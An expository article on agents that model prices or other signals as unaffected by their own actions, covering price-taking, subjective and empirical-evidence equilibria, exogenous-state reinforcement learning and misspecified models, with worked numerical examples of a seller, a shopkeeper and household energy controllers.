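# Treating observed signals as exogenous in learned environment models

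## What it means to treat a signal as exogenous

In decision theory, game theory and the theory of learning, an agent treats a signal, such as a price, a demand figure or another player's move, as exogenous when its model of that signal leaves out any effect of its own actions. This assumption is very nearly true for a wheat farmer watching the world price of wheat, but it is false for the only baker in a village, because a baker who doubles the number of loaves will have to sell them for less. A baker who makes the assumption will go wrong even with records as careful as the farmer's and the same way of reasoning from them.

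Economists call the most common form of this assumption price-taking. Arslan and Yüksel (2020) note in *Subjective Equilibria under Beliefs of Exogenous Uncertainty for Dynamic Games* that competitive equilibrium depends on it, since buyers and sellers in that theory optimise against market prices they take as given. Arslan and Yüksel extend the idea to games with many periods and chance events. Each player wrongly believes that a shared variable, such as a price, is unaffected by what the players do.

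### Agents, signals and policies

An agent is anything that chooses among actions based on what it has observed, such as a household, a firm, a player in a game or a learning algorithm. In each period it takes an action $a$ and observes a signal $s$. Its policy (game theorists usually say "strategy") is the rule that turns past observations into an action, possibly with some randomness. The agent also has its own state $x$, such as the stock in its warehouse. Its payoff in each period depends on $x$, $a$ and $s$.

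Payoffs that arrive later usually count for less. An agent with discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a payoff $t$ periods away by $\delta^t$ and maximises the expected sum. At $\delta = 0.9$, a payoff of 10 two periods from now is worth 8.1 today.

When an agent follows one policy for long enough, the share of periods in which each signal appears usually settles to a steady value, called the signal's long-run frequency. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) describes these frequencies through a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities over states and actions that stays the same from one period to the next. The frequencies depend on both the policy and the world, and an agent that learns from experience has only these frequencies to learn from.

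A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Arslan and Yüksel stress that a player at a Nash equilibrium has to account for both the direct effect of a decision on its own costs and the indirect effect on those costs through the shared environment. A player with an exogenous model accounts for only the direct effect.

### The missing arrow

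Hamed, Marden and Shamma (2026), in *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*, write down both the process that generates an agent's signals and the process that the agent presumes. The true environment has a state $w$, which the agent never sees directly. In a market, $w$ might include the stocks that competitors hold. The agent has a memory $z$ of past signals instead. With a prime for next period's value, and in slightly simplified form, the two processes are:

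| | True process | Exogenous model |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | $w' \sim \Phi(w, a)$ | absent |
| Signal | $s \sim M(w)$ | $s \sim \mu(z)$ |
| Agent's memory | $z' = l(z, s)$ | $z' = l(z, s)$ |
| Agent's own state | $x' \sim \varphi(x, s, a)$ | $x' \sim \varphi(x, s, a)$ |
| Payoff | $g(x, a, s)$ | $g(x, a, s)$ |

The sign $\sim$ means "follows the distribution". $\Phi$ gives the probability of each next state of the environment, given its current state and all the agents' actions, and $M$ gives the probability of each signal in each state. The rule $l$ updates the memory, for instance by keeping only the latest signal. The agent estimates $\mu$ from its own observations.

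In the true process, the action changes the environment's next state, which changes the next signal: $a \to w' \to s'$. The exogenous model has no arrow from $a$ to any present or future signal, but it has $z \to s$, so past signals predict new ones. The agent's behaviour still affects the data, and the estimate of $\mu$ includes this effect as if it were a property of the surroundings.

A numerical example from Hamed and colleagues shows how little such a model may contain. Two agents share an environment with four states, and its transition probabilities put nine-tenths of their weight on a component that depends on both agents' actions. The first agent sees one of two signals and remembers only the last. At equilibrium, its model includes neither agent's action and predicts the next signal from the last one alone: signal 1 has probability 0.67 after signal 1 and 0.54 after signal 2.

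The general definition is a little looser than the table because it lets the estimate also depend on the agent's own state, $\mu(z, x)$. Since actions change $x$, this allows for some influence by the agent on the signals. The agent can expect that a different action now will put it in a different state, where other signals are more likely. The strict exogenous model, $\mu(z)$, rules this out. The difference hardly matters in the numerical example, since the probabilities are the same, to two decimals, in either of the agent's own states.

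The last two rows of the table are the same in both columns. An agent with an exogenous model still plans for the effects of its actions on its own state and payoff. In Dudebout's trading example in *Empirical-evidence Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, an agent can buy one unit of an asset, sell one or hold, at a price that is either low or high. The agent takes into account that buying adds a unit to its holdings and costs it the going price. It leaves out only the possibility that its buying helps to make the price high.

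Arslan and Yüksel's energy example can be used to calculate the error from ignoring one's own effect on a signal. Each consumer uses 0, 1 or 2 units, each unit is worth 1 to the consumer, and the price per unit equals average consumption. Suppose ten consumers use one unit each, so the price is 1, and one of them considers using a second. If it takes the price as given, it expects to pay 2 for energy worth 2. But its second unit raises the average to 1.1, so it pays 2.2, which is 0.2 more than it expected. With a thousand consumers, the same mistake costs 0.002.

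Here the price responds within the period. In the set-up of Hamed and colleagues an action shows up in the signal only a period later, and either kind of response counts as influence. (Some environments respond to the policy itself, as when someone predicts the agent's choice before it acts, and that is a separate difficulty.)

A Nash player also takes the other players' policies as given, but those policies can depend on the player's own behaviour. If a rival shop always matches last week's lowest price, a Nash player holds that rule fixed and foresees that cutting its own price today will lead the rival to cut next week. A player with an exogenous model holds fixed how often the rival cuts its price, perhaps after particular sequences of past prices, and sees no connection between those cuts and its own plans.

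Sometimes the exogenous model is correct. Hamed and colleagues mention, as one application, a firm whose decisions affect its inventory but not commodity prices. They observe that if actions move neither the environment nor the agents' own states, the long-run signal frequencies are the same under every policy, so there is one right model to learn. When the signal does respond to actions, the frequencies can shift with the policy, and the strict exogenous model is misspecified. In Esponda and Pouzo's usage, this means that the agent's set of hypotheses does not include the true process, so more data will not lead the agent to it.

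An agent can also account for one channel of its influence and leave out another. Esponda and Pouzo study a monopolist facing an unknown demand function, where a sale today changes the chance of a sale tomorrow. The monopolist wrongly believes that today's sales don't affect tomorrow's, though it may still recognize that it influences today's sales.

### A seller and its price

One small example will serve for much of what follows. A seller chooses an output $q$ each period, at a cost of $q^2/2$. The price it receives is

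$$p = 12 - bq + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise that averages zero and $b$, which is zero or more, measures how far each extra unit pushes the price down. That is the true process. The seller's exogenous model is

$$p = m + \varepsilon,$$

where $m$ is a number that the seller estimates from the prices it has seen. Output is the action and price is the signal. Nothing carries over from one period to the next, so discounting plays no part.

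The seller knows its cost function and that revenue is price times output. Its expected profit is $(12 - bq)q - q^2/2$, but it believes it is $mq - q^2/2$. Suppose $b = 1$ and the seller has been producing 5 units. The price has averaged 7, so it sets $m = 7$, which accurately summarizes its records. Average profit has been $35 - 12.5 = 22.5$. Under the seller's model, producing 7 units would yield an average profit of $49 - 24.5 = 24.5$. In fact, the average price would fall to 5, revenue would stay at 35, and profit would drop to 10.5.

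The seller would then see lower prices and revise $m$. Finding the output at which its belief and its prices eventually agree requires a separate calculation, which belongs with the question of how a wrong model can fit the data.

### Constant, independent and uncorrelated signals

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) defines uncertainty as exogenous if it does not depend on the agents' decisions, which is the usual definition in game theory. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) uses much the same definition and cautions in a footnote that it should not be equated with other meanings of the word, including those in economics. Several related ideas are easy to mistake for this one.

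An exogenous signal need not be constant. The weather is exogenous to the farmer and changes daily. Some theories do assume constancy. In the stationary equilibrium of Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2011), players optimise as though the distribution of the other players' states stayed fixed at its long-run average. That assumption is stronger and easier to refute. Arslan and Yüksel point out that in this kind of equilibrium, a player in a finite population can see the supposedly constant quantity change and reject the hypothesis. A signal can also be constant without being exogenous. With $b = 1$ and no noise in the market, if the seller produced 5 units every period, it would always see a price of exactly 7, even though its own output partly determined that price.

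An exogenous signal may also depend on its own past values in any way. When Arslan and Yüksel call a sequence "independent exogenous", they mean that it is independent of the other basic sources of chance in the system, such as the random shocks to a player's own state. The memory $z$ is meant to capture patterns within the sequence. For example, an agent can learn that high prices tend to follow high prices without supposing that it influences them.

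The econometric usage is more confusing because it applies the word to a different variable. In a regression, an explanatory variable is exogenous if it is uncorrelated with the error term $\varepsilon$, which stands for everything else that affects the outcome. To estimate $b$ by regressing price on output, an economist needs *output* to be exogenous in this sense. If a seller chose its output by rolling a die, output would meet this condition, and the regression would recover $b$ given enough periods. But if $b$ is above zero, the *price* in that market is endogenous in the game theorist's sense, because the seller's output helps set it.

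In game theory, a signal is exogenous to an agent if changing the agent's action, and leaving everything else alone, would not change the signal's probabilities. This is a causal claim, so whether the action and signal are correlated is poor evidence for or against it.

Suppose the seller gets a perfect forecast of $\varepsilon$, which is $+2$ in good periods and $-2$ in bad ones, and produces $5 + \varepsilon$. If $b = 0$, it sells 7 units at a price of 14 in good periods and 3 units at a price of 10 in bad ones. Output has no effect on price, so the price is exogenous, but it is still strongly correlated with the seller's action.

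Now let $b = 1$, so that each unit of output lowers the price by 1, and keep the same forecast and policy. In good periods the seller produces 7 units and the price is $12 - 7 + 2 = 7$. In bad periods the seller produces 3 units and the price is $12 - 3 - 2 = 7$. The price stays the same because the seller produces more when demand is stronger, and the stronger demand exactly offsets the effect of the extra output. Anyone reading the seller's records would wrongly conclude that output does not affect the price.

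## Why agents make the assumption

An agent that leaves its own influence out of its model has a much smaller planning problem. It also doesn't have to guess how its signal arises or who else helps to produce it. Both benefits hold whether or not the assumption is true. The agent also needs less data, because it can use the same records to work out how well many different policies would have done, but this works only if the signal is exogenous.

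### A smaller planning problem

In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the current state, and that state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent can solve the problem by computing a Q-value for each state and action, which is the reward it expects over time if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. In each state it then takes the action with the highest Q-value.

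If the agent sees only a signal, it faces a partially observed problem. It has to keep a probability for every possible hidden state of the environment and update them all after each signal. Hamed and colleagues point out that such problems are notoriously hard to compute, and that the standard treatment assumes a perfect model of the environment and of the opponents. To predict its next signal, an agent would need to know the opponents' policies and whatever those policies respond to.

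The two-agent example shows how much larger the full problem is. Each agent has two states of its own, remembers one of two signals and chooses between two actions. With its simple model of the signal, an agent distinguishes four situations and computes eight Q-values. To treat the problem in full, it would first have to know the other agent's policy. It would then keep a probability for each of the 16 combinations of the four environment states with the other agent's two states and two memories, and its best action could depend on the exact probabilities. A third agent of the same kind would raise the number of combinations to 64.

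Arslan and Yüksel had in mind automatic controllers that schedule many households' electricity use based on a real-time price. The price depends on the total load and on how much renewable power is available, so each controller's best schedule depends on the others'. A controller that treats the price as exogenous, with known probabilities, can plan from its own household's needs and budget alone.

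A two-period version of one of their examples shows what such a plan looks like. Let $x$ be how far a house is above its target temperature, $a$ how much more energy than normal its heater uses, and $s$ how far the price is above normal. The house's next temperature is $x + a$ plus noise. Each period costs $x^2 + a^2 + 2sa$, and the final temperature costs another $x^2$. A controller that takes the price as exogenous should use, in the first period,

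$$a_0 = -0.6\,x_0 - 0.4\,E[s_0] + 0.2\,E[s_1],$$

where $E$ marks the value it expects. If the house is 5 degrees too cold and the controller expects normal prices, it uses 3 units more than normal. If it expects the next price to be 5 above normal, it uses 4 and heats the house early. The other houses don't appear in the rule, and neither does their number.

A controller that accounts for its own influence has more to do. The price in this example is average use plus noise, so the first price gives information about how cold the other houses are, which helps predict the second price. To get this information, the controller must subtract its own share of the load from the first price. Its second-period use then depends on its own earlier use as well as on temperature and price. This is its best reply only when all the others follow the simple rule. If they are strategic too, each reply changes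 the problem for everyone else. Arslan and Yüksel find a single equilibrium among price-takers in the two-period game, but say that the Nash equilibria are harder to obtain and that it is unclear whether Nash policies are even linear.

Coordination would not be easy either. If the controllers agreed to minimise the whole system's cost, they could search for a joint plan step by step. But they would have to share how the price responds to load, each unit's current plan, forecasts of the random influences and exact temperature dynamics. Arslan and Yüksel consider this impractical.

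These are strong reasons not to model the other agents in full, but much weaker reasons to leave out the agent's *own* action, which is a separate simplification. The seller from the previous section, whose price is $12 - bq + \varepsilon$, needs only one more number, $b$, to account for its influence. It would then produce $12/(1 + 2b)$ units, without modelling any rival. One number won't always be enough, especially when the agent's influence passes through the hidden states of others, as it does with the houses. Still, an agent with little computing power could often include a rough term for its own effect.

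### Not knowing how the signal arises

The players in Arslan and Yüksel's games know their own costs and remember their own actions and past prices, but they know nothing about the other players or the rule that sets the price. Most households are in a similar position, since an electricity bill shows the price but not the formula behind it.

This ignorance doesn't by itself favour an exogenous model. An agent that has no idea whether its actions matter could give some probability to each possibility, whereas an exogenous model gives influence a probability of zero. (The belief that one's influence is tiny because the population is large is a different justification, which rests on knowing something about the market.)

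But the agent needs some belief about actions it has never taken, and its records don't contain one. An exogenous model fills the gap by assuming the signal would have been the same. Other ways of filling it can lead to strange results. Arslan and Yüksel compare their equilibrium with an older kind, in which a consumer holds a separate belief about the price for each amount it might use, and only the belief about the amount it does use has to be right. In the energy example from the previous section, where a unit is worth 1, everyone may then stay switched off at a price of zero because each consumer believes that using any energy would raise the price to 1 or more, whereas a price-taker who saw a price of zero would switch on.

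The exogenous model can be a sensible first guess for an agent that knows very little. It is harder to justify for an agent that can easily vary its actions and watch the signal, because that agent could test whether its actions affect the signal.

### One record for every policy

Suppose a shopkeeper orders stock each morning at 1 per unit, sells it at 2 and throws away whatever is left in the evening. Over three days, customers ask for 4, 7 and 5 units. If the orders have no effect on demand, the shopkeeper can replay these three days with any order size:

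| Daily order | Units sold | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 | 28 | 15 | 13 |
| 6 | 4 + 6 + 5 = 15 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 7 | 4 + 7 + 5 = 16 | 32 | 21 | 11 |

Ordering 5 a day earns 13 and ordering 7 earns 11, and the shopkeeper knows both figures without having tried either. Replay also works for policies that react to events. Ordering 5 on the first day and the previous day's demand on each later day earns $3 + 4 + 3 = 10$.

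Without replay, the shopkeeper would have to try each policy on different days and couldn't easily tell whether one did better by luck. Replay compares all of them on the same days. It needs records of demand rather than sales, because sales can't exceed what the shop had in stock. Three days are far too few to show that 5 is the best order in the long run.

A trace also shows that perfect foresight would have earned 16, by ordering 4, 7 and 5, but nobody who has to order in the morning can count on that. Some methods learn policies from such after-the-fact plans. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) bounds the resulting loss from above by the hindsight bias, whose size depends on the problem. This bias is roughly the error from judging today's choices as if the agent would know the future when it made later ones.

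Now suppose demand does respond to the orders. The shopkeeper recorded the three days while ordering 7, so every customer was served. With an order of 5, two customers would have found the shelf empty on the second day. If those two then went elsewhere on the third day, demand would have been 3 instead of 5, and the order of 5 would have earned $3 + 5 + 1 = 9$, less than the 11 from ordering 7. The replay therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order, even though every number in the trace is correct.

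### Learning when part of the state is exogenous

Reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn policies from trial and reward, has a general form of the shopkeeper's problem. It splits the state into a part $x$ that the agent can affect and an exogenous signal $s$. The probabilities of the next state then factor:

$$P(x', s' \mid x, s, a) = P(s' \mid s)\,P(x' \mid x, s, a).$$

The action $a$ does not appear in the first factor. In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026), all the randomness comes from the exogenous part, such as demand, arrivals or prices. Given those, $x$ follows a fixed rule.

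In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) work out how much this structure helps an agent that already knows how its own part of the state changes. For instance, a share trader knows how a purchase changes its holdings and cash, and only has to learn how prices move.

An ordinary learner counts how often each next state follows a given state and action, so it must try every action often enough. Many algorithms encourage this by adding a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions. The learner that Maran and colleagues propose counts only how often one signal follows another, which it observes regardless of its actions. It therefore needs no bonus and always takes the action that currently looks best. They also adapt Q-learning, which adjusts Q-values directly from experience. Each time their version observes the signal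 change, it uses a general form of replay to update the Q-values of every action in each of the agent's own states, paired with the signal's previous value.

They measure the loss from learning by regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Let $N_x$ be the number of own states, $N_s$ the number of signals and $A$ the number of actions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the upper bounds on regret for the two versions of Q-learning are

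$$\sqrt{H^5 N_x N_s A K} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{H^5 N_s K}.$$

In Maran and colleagues' trading test, the agent holds between 0 and 100 shares and picks its next holding from the same 101 values. The second bound is therefore smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{101 \times 101} = 101$. The agent still needs time to learn the price process. Maran and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a problem of this kind on which regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{N_s K}$.

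The new algorithms learned much faster in simulation. In one test, a taxi moved around a five-by-five grid where traffic blocked three points at random. The new algorithm that estimates the signal's probabilities found the best policy within a few episodes, while the standard method needed thousands. In the trading test, with 1,000 possible prices, the new version of Q-learning settled within 10 to 100 episodes, while ordinary Q-learning improved slowly.

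In these comparisons, the new algorithms treat traffic and prices as exogenous and also start with a correct model of how the taxi and the holdings move. The standard learners have neither advantage, so the tests don't show how much of the gain comes from assuming exogeneity. Both simulators also make the signal exogenous by construction, so the results measure the benefit of the assumption only when it is true.

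Wan and colleagues study how much it matters whether the agent sees the exogenous part. In one of their examples, a vendor's deliveries arrive after a delay, so its own state has to include every outstanding order. With ten possible order sizes and a five-day delay, there are 100,000 combinations of outstanding orders, though demand may take only a few levels. The lowest regret that any method can guarantee grows as $H\sqrt{rK}$ when the vendor sees demand and as $Hr\sqrt{K}$ when it doesn't, where $r$ is a measure of complexity that never exceeds the number of exogenous states. At $r = 25$, hiding demand makes this regret about five times as large. Neither expression depends on the number of order combinations. Wan and colleagues assume here that the exogenous state is drawn independently each period, which is more restrictive than the factoring above.

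### Finding the exogenous part

So far the agent has known which variables are exogenous. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, try to find them in the data, for the different purpose of removing noise from the reward. In a mobile phone network, for example, the share of users with a slow connection depends heavily on how many people are using the network, so a good network setting tried during a busy hour can look worse than a bad one tried at night.

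They assume that the reward is the sum of two terms, one that depends only on the exogenous variables and one that may depend on everything. The total expected reward then splits in the same way. No policy can change the exogenous term, so a policy that is best for the remaining reward is also best for the whole. The policy may still respond to the exogenous variables, and often it should, as when a trader responds to the price. Wan and colleagues warn that a policy that ignores these variables need not be optimal.

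Removing the exogenous reward doesn't always speed up learning. Let $B_s$ be the total exogenous reward over a trial and $B_x$ the rest. The number of trials needed to estimate a policy's value grows with the variance of what the agent adds up. The variance of the full reward is

$$\operatorname{Var}(B_s) + \operatorname{Var}(B_x) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(B_s, B_x),$$

so dropping $B_s$ helps only if $\operatorname{Var}(B_s) > -2\operatorname{Cov}(B_s, B_x)$. If the two rewards tend to move in opposite directions, each cancels some of the other's noise, and removing one can make matters worse.

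To find the exogenous variables, Dietterich and colleagues first let the agent explore and record what happens. They then search for combinations of state variables whose next values can't be predicted any better by adding the action or the rest of the state, and accept those with a partial correlation below 0.05. Finally, they use the accepted variables to predict the reward and train the agent on the remainder.

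They tested the method on a simulated phone network they built from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. The agent chose the signal strength at which a user could switch to another frequency band. With the exogenous reward removed, Q-learning settled after 165 steps. By then, ordinary Q-learning had reached 73% of the same improvement over the manufacturer's settings, and it needed another 90 steps for the rest.

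Dietterich and colleagues built an artificial problem in which the two rewards moved in opposite directions, so that the variance condition failed (its left side was 0.235 and its right side 0.388). An agent that knew the intended split learned more slowly than one trained on the full reward, as the theory predicts. But agents that used the discovered splits learned about as fast as the one trained on the full reward. The researchers concluded that their methods had found more exogenous structure than they knew was there.

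They may well be right, but a variable can pass the test without being exogenous. Partial correlation detects only linear dependence, and a threshold can let through a variable that the actions affect slightly. The test also depends on how the agent chose its actions. The seller whose forecast kept its price constant at 7 would have found no correlation between output and price, even though each unit lowered the price by 1. Random exploration protects against this. Maran and colleagues report that Trimponias and Dietterich later defined exogenous variables through causal graphs, which is closer to the meaning used here.

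### Correct and convenient partitions

A partition of the state is correct if the true probabilities factor as the equation requires. Writing a problem in that form is not evidence that they do, because Wan and colleagues prove that *any* decision process with finitely many states, actions and possible rewards has a representation with an exogenous part. One way to see why is to imagine a list, drawn at random before the agent acts, of what would follow from each possible action. The list is exogenous because the agent's actions don't affect it, but the agent sees only the entry for the action it took.

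In the seller's market, the price depends on output and the exogenous noise $\varepsilon$. A partition that puts the price on the exogenous side along with $\varepsilon$ is convenient but incorrect if $b$ is above zero. A seller that knew $b$ could still replay recorded prices by adding $bq$ back to each one and then subtracting $b$ times the output it wanted to test. With $b = 1$, a price of 7 recorded at 5 units becomes 12 at zero output and 5 at 7 units.

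Maran and colleagues handle trading in a similar way. They present the price as exogenous to a small investor, whose trades barely affect it. For larger trades, they rely on earlier work showing that, under mild assumptions, the trader's effect on the price can go into the reward instead. In their test, selling $n$ shares in one step carries a cost proportional to $n^2$, and the price process stays independent of the agent's actions. The partition stays correct as long as the cost term is right, but a record of prices alone isn't enough to determine the size of that term.

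In their reservoir example, Maran and colleagues treat the net inflow as exogenous, while the operator controls the water level by releasing water. But net inflow includes evaporation, which depends on the surface area and so possibly on the level. They note that the partition holds for a reservoir with nearly vertical walls and little evaporation compared with the water coming in, and an engineer can check both conditions.

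In the phone network, whether the number of users is exogenous may depend on the time scale. Over a few days, the signal settings probably have little effect on it. But if poor service gradually drives customers to another operator, the number is endogenous, and five days of data would hardly show this.

The regret bounds hold only if the partition is correct, but the algorithms still return a policy and an estimate of its value when the partition is chosen for convenience. Because they omit the exploration bonus, they don't favor actions that would reveal an error in the partition.

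## Wrong models that agree with the data

An agent can leave its own influence out of its model, check the model against its records every period and never find a mistake. The seller from the first section, for example, has cost $q^2/2$ and faces the price $12 - bq + \varepsilon$. But it believes the price is $m + \varepsilon$ however much it produces, and it sets $m$ to the average price it has seen.

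### Where the seller comes to rest

Under this belief, the seller expects a profit of $mq - q^2/2$, which is highest at $q = m$, so it supplies $m$ units. With $b = 1$, the actual average price is $12 - q$, so the seller's belief matches the prices it observes only if $m = 12 - q$. Both conditions hold only at $q = m = 6$. The seller then supplies 6 units, receives the average price of 6 that it expected, and earns $36 - 18 = 18$ a period.

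If it supplied 4 units, the price would average 8 and it would earn $32 - 8 = 24$. It doesn't, because it works out the profit from every other output at a price of 6:

| Output | Profit the seller expects | True average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 7 | 17.5 | 10.5 |

The seller thinks it would lose 2 by cutting output from 6 to 4, but it would actually gain 6. It can check its predictions only against the row for an output of 6, where they are correct.

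More data will not reveal the model's error, because as long as output stays at 6, the price is $6 + \varepsilon$ both in reality and in the model. The two prices have the same average, spread and pattern over time, and would differ only at outputs the seller never tries. If the seller started at 4, it wouldn't stay there, because an average price of 8 would lead it to produce 8.

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) traces this view of equilibrium in economics to the 1970s, when Hahn described equilibrium as a state in which new data no longer lead anyone to revise their theory. Arrow and Green added that outcomes should follow the whole distribution that agents anticipate, not just match its average. Later equilibrium concepts differ considerably in how much of the data a model has to match.

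### The true distribution, wrongly taken as exogenous

*Subjective Equilibria under Beliefs of Exogenous Uncertainty in Stochastic Dynamic Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2020) generalises the seller's resting point to games with many players and periods. In a subjective equilibrium under beliefs of exogenous uncertainty (SEBEU), each player does best against the true distribution of its signal, but wrongly believes that its actions cannot change that distribution.

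To state this exactly, let $\sigma_i$ be player $i$'s policy, $\sigma_{-i}$ the policies of all the others, and $\sigma$ the whole set. When everyone follows $\sigma$, the sequence of signals has some probability distribution, $\zeta_\sigma$. There are then two ways to work out a player's expected total payoff:

- $W_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})$ is the true payoff, with the signals arising from everyone's behaviour.
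- $U_i(\sigma_i, \zeta)$ is the payoff if nature draws the signals from a fixed distribution $\zeta$, independently of what player $i$ does and of the random shocks to its own state.

Arslan and Yüksel write their conditions for costs that players minimise. For payoffs, the conditions compare as follows, where $\tilde\sigma_i$ is any other policy that player $i$ could use:

| | SEBEU | Nash equilibrium |
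|---|---|---|
| Condition for every player | $U_i(\sigma_i, \zeta_\sigma) \ge U_i(\tilde\sigma_i, \zeta_\sigma)$ | $W_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) \ge W_i(\tilde\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i})$ |
| What the player holds fixed when it considers switching | the distribution of signals | the other players' policies |
| What it expects to change | its own actions, states and payoffs | all of these, and the signals |
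| Seller's payoff from output $q$ at $b = 1$ | $18 - (q-6)^2/2$ | $24 - 3(q-4)^2/2$ |
| Seller's output | 6 | 4 |

With one player and nobody to respond to, the Nash condition just says that the seller chooses its truly best output.

The SEBEU condition uses the same $\zeta_\sigma$ on both sides of the inequality. A true comparison would put the distribution that $\tilde\sigma_i$ generates on the right-hand side. The equilibrium reflects the player's influence because the current policy determines $\zeta_\sigma$, but the player doesn't account for that influence when comparing policies.

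A SEBEU is marginally consistent by definition, which means that the player expects the right frequencies for the signal taken alone. This requirement is quite strong because $\zeta_\sigma$ covers whole sequences, so if high prices tend to come in runs, the player has to know it. Joint consistency also requires the player to be right about how the signal varies with its own actions. The seller that always produces 6 meets both requirements, but it meets joint consistency only because its action never varies.

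### When the seller has to randomise

Suppose the seller can make only 4 units or 8. If it believes the average price is $m$, it expects to earn $4m - 8$ from the small batch and $8m - 32$ from the large one, so it prefers the large batch if $m$ is above 6 and the small one if $m$ is below 6. But the price averages 8 if the seller always makes the small batch and 4 if it always makes the large one. In both cases it wants to switch, so no fixed choice is a SEBEU.

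Now suppose the seller chooses its batch size each period by tossing a fair coin. The price averages 8 when it makes the small batch and 4 when it makes the large one, for an overall average of 6. At a price of 6, the seller expects to earn 16 from either batch and is willing to let the coin decide, so this is a SEBEU. Its belief matches the marginal distributions of batch size and price but not their joint distribution. The seller actually earns 24 from the small batch and nothing from the large one, or 12 on average.

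Arslan and Yüksel prove that a SEBEU exists if players may randomise and certain regularity conditions hold. Roughly, the sets of states, actions, signals and shocks must be compact, and costs and dynamics must be continuous. Finite sets meet these conditions automatically. If the game never ends, costs must also be bounded and players must discount the future.

The proof starts from any set of randomised policies, finds the distribution of signals they generate, and then finds each player's best replies to that distribution. A SEBEU is a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best reply to the signals that the set generates. A fixed-point theorem due to Fan and Glicksberg guarantees that one exists, provided that each player's best replies form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two best replies is also a best reply. If the seller can't randomise, its best reply jumps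 from 4 to 8 as $m$ passes 6, and there is no fixed point because it would have to lie between those two values. If some players are identical, there is also a SEBEU in which they all use the same policy.

Strictly, a player with a mixed policy picks one complete plan at random before play begins. A player that remembers everything it has seen and done can get the same result by randomising afresh in each period, as the seller does.

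Arslan and Yüksel give conditions under which players don't need to randomise in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Large groups of identical players in a deterministic environment can also come close to a SEBEU without randomising, if they split among several fixed plans in about the right proportions. For example, with a thousand sellers instead of one, 500 could make the small batch and 500 the large.

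### Matching what the agent remembers

An agent with a short memory would struggle to know the distribution of entire sequences. The empirical-evidence equilibrium (EEE), which Dudebout and Shamma introduced in 2012, requires the agent's simple model to match the data only on the statistics that the model tracks.

Hamed and colleagues define an EEE in the notation of the first section, where $z$ is the agent's memory of past signals, $x$ is its own state, and $\mu(z,x)[s]$ is the probability that its model assigns to signal $s$. A set of policies and models is an EEE if it meets two conditions for every agent.

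The first is optimality. In each situation $(z,x)$ the agent takes an action with the highest Q-value, where

$$Q(z,x,a) = E_\mu\!\left[g(x,a,s) + \delta \max_{a'} Q(z',x',a')\right].$$

The subscript says that the agent takes this expectation under its own model. The second condition is consistency:

$$\mu(z,x)[s] = \lim_{t\to\infty} \Pr(s_t = s \mid z_t = z,\; x_t = x).$$

Here the probability is the true one when all the agents follow their policies. Hamed and colleagues assume that the whole system has a single stationary distribution $\pi$, whatever its starting point. The limit then exists, and since the signal depends on the environment's hidden state $w$ through $M$, it equals

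$$\mu(z,x)[s] = \frac{\sum_w \pi(w,z,x)\,M(w)[s]}{\sum_w \pi(w,z,x)}.$$

The agent doesn't need to know any of the terms on the right. It can count how often $s$ appeared in the periods when its memory was $z$ and its state was $x$. Its own influence enters through $\pi$, which depends on everyone's policy.

A model with a longer memory has to match the data more closely. Dudebout calls a model depth-$k$ consistent if it gives the right probability to every string of $k+1$ signals. At depth 0, only the frequencies of single signals have to be right, so a fair coin is a consistent model of the repeating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, .... At depth 1 the coin fails, because it gives 00 a probability of 1/4 and 00 never appears.

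In the numerical example of Hamed and colleagues, which has depth 1, the first agent's two probabilities for signal 1, 0.67 and 0.54, give an overall probability of 0.62. An agent with no memory watching the same signals would always predict 0.62. Its predictions would also be right on average, but it would miss information that helps predict the next signal.

Dudebout shows that, for every depth and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is an EEE in which the models are exactly consistent and each policy is within $\epsilon$ of optimal under its model. The proof maps policies to consistent models, and those models back to nearly optimal policies. This map is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies. The tolerance matters because an exactly optimal choice can jump when the model changes slightly, as the seller's choice of batch does, while a nearly optimal one can shift gradually. Hamed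 and colleagues prove convergence for agents that optimise exactly, but they assume that an exact EEE exists.

They also report that EEE and Nash equilibrium are the same in finite one-shot games. This makes sense if the signal is the other players' actions, since players who move simultaneously cannot respond to each other. The seller also makes a single decision each period, but its price responds within the period, which is enough to make the output it settles on differ from its best output.

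### The best fit in a wrong family

In a SEBEU or an EEE, the agent's model matches some set of frequencies exactly. But none of the hypotheses an agent considers may be able to do this. Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2016) instead requires the agent to believe whichever hypothesis fits its data most closely.

They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of what happens and the probability the hypothesis gave it. If $P(s \mid a)$ is the true probability of signal $s$ after action $a$, and $P_\theta(s \mid a)$ is its probability under hypothesis $\theta$, then

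$$K(\theta, a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,\ln\frac{P(s \mid a)}{P_\theta(s \mid a)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping the two distributions generally changes the divergence, so it isn't an ordinary distance.

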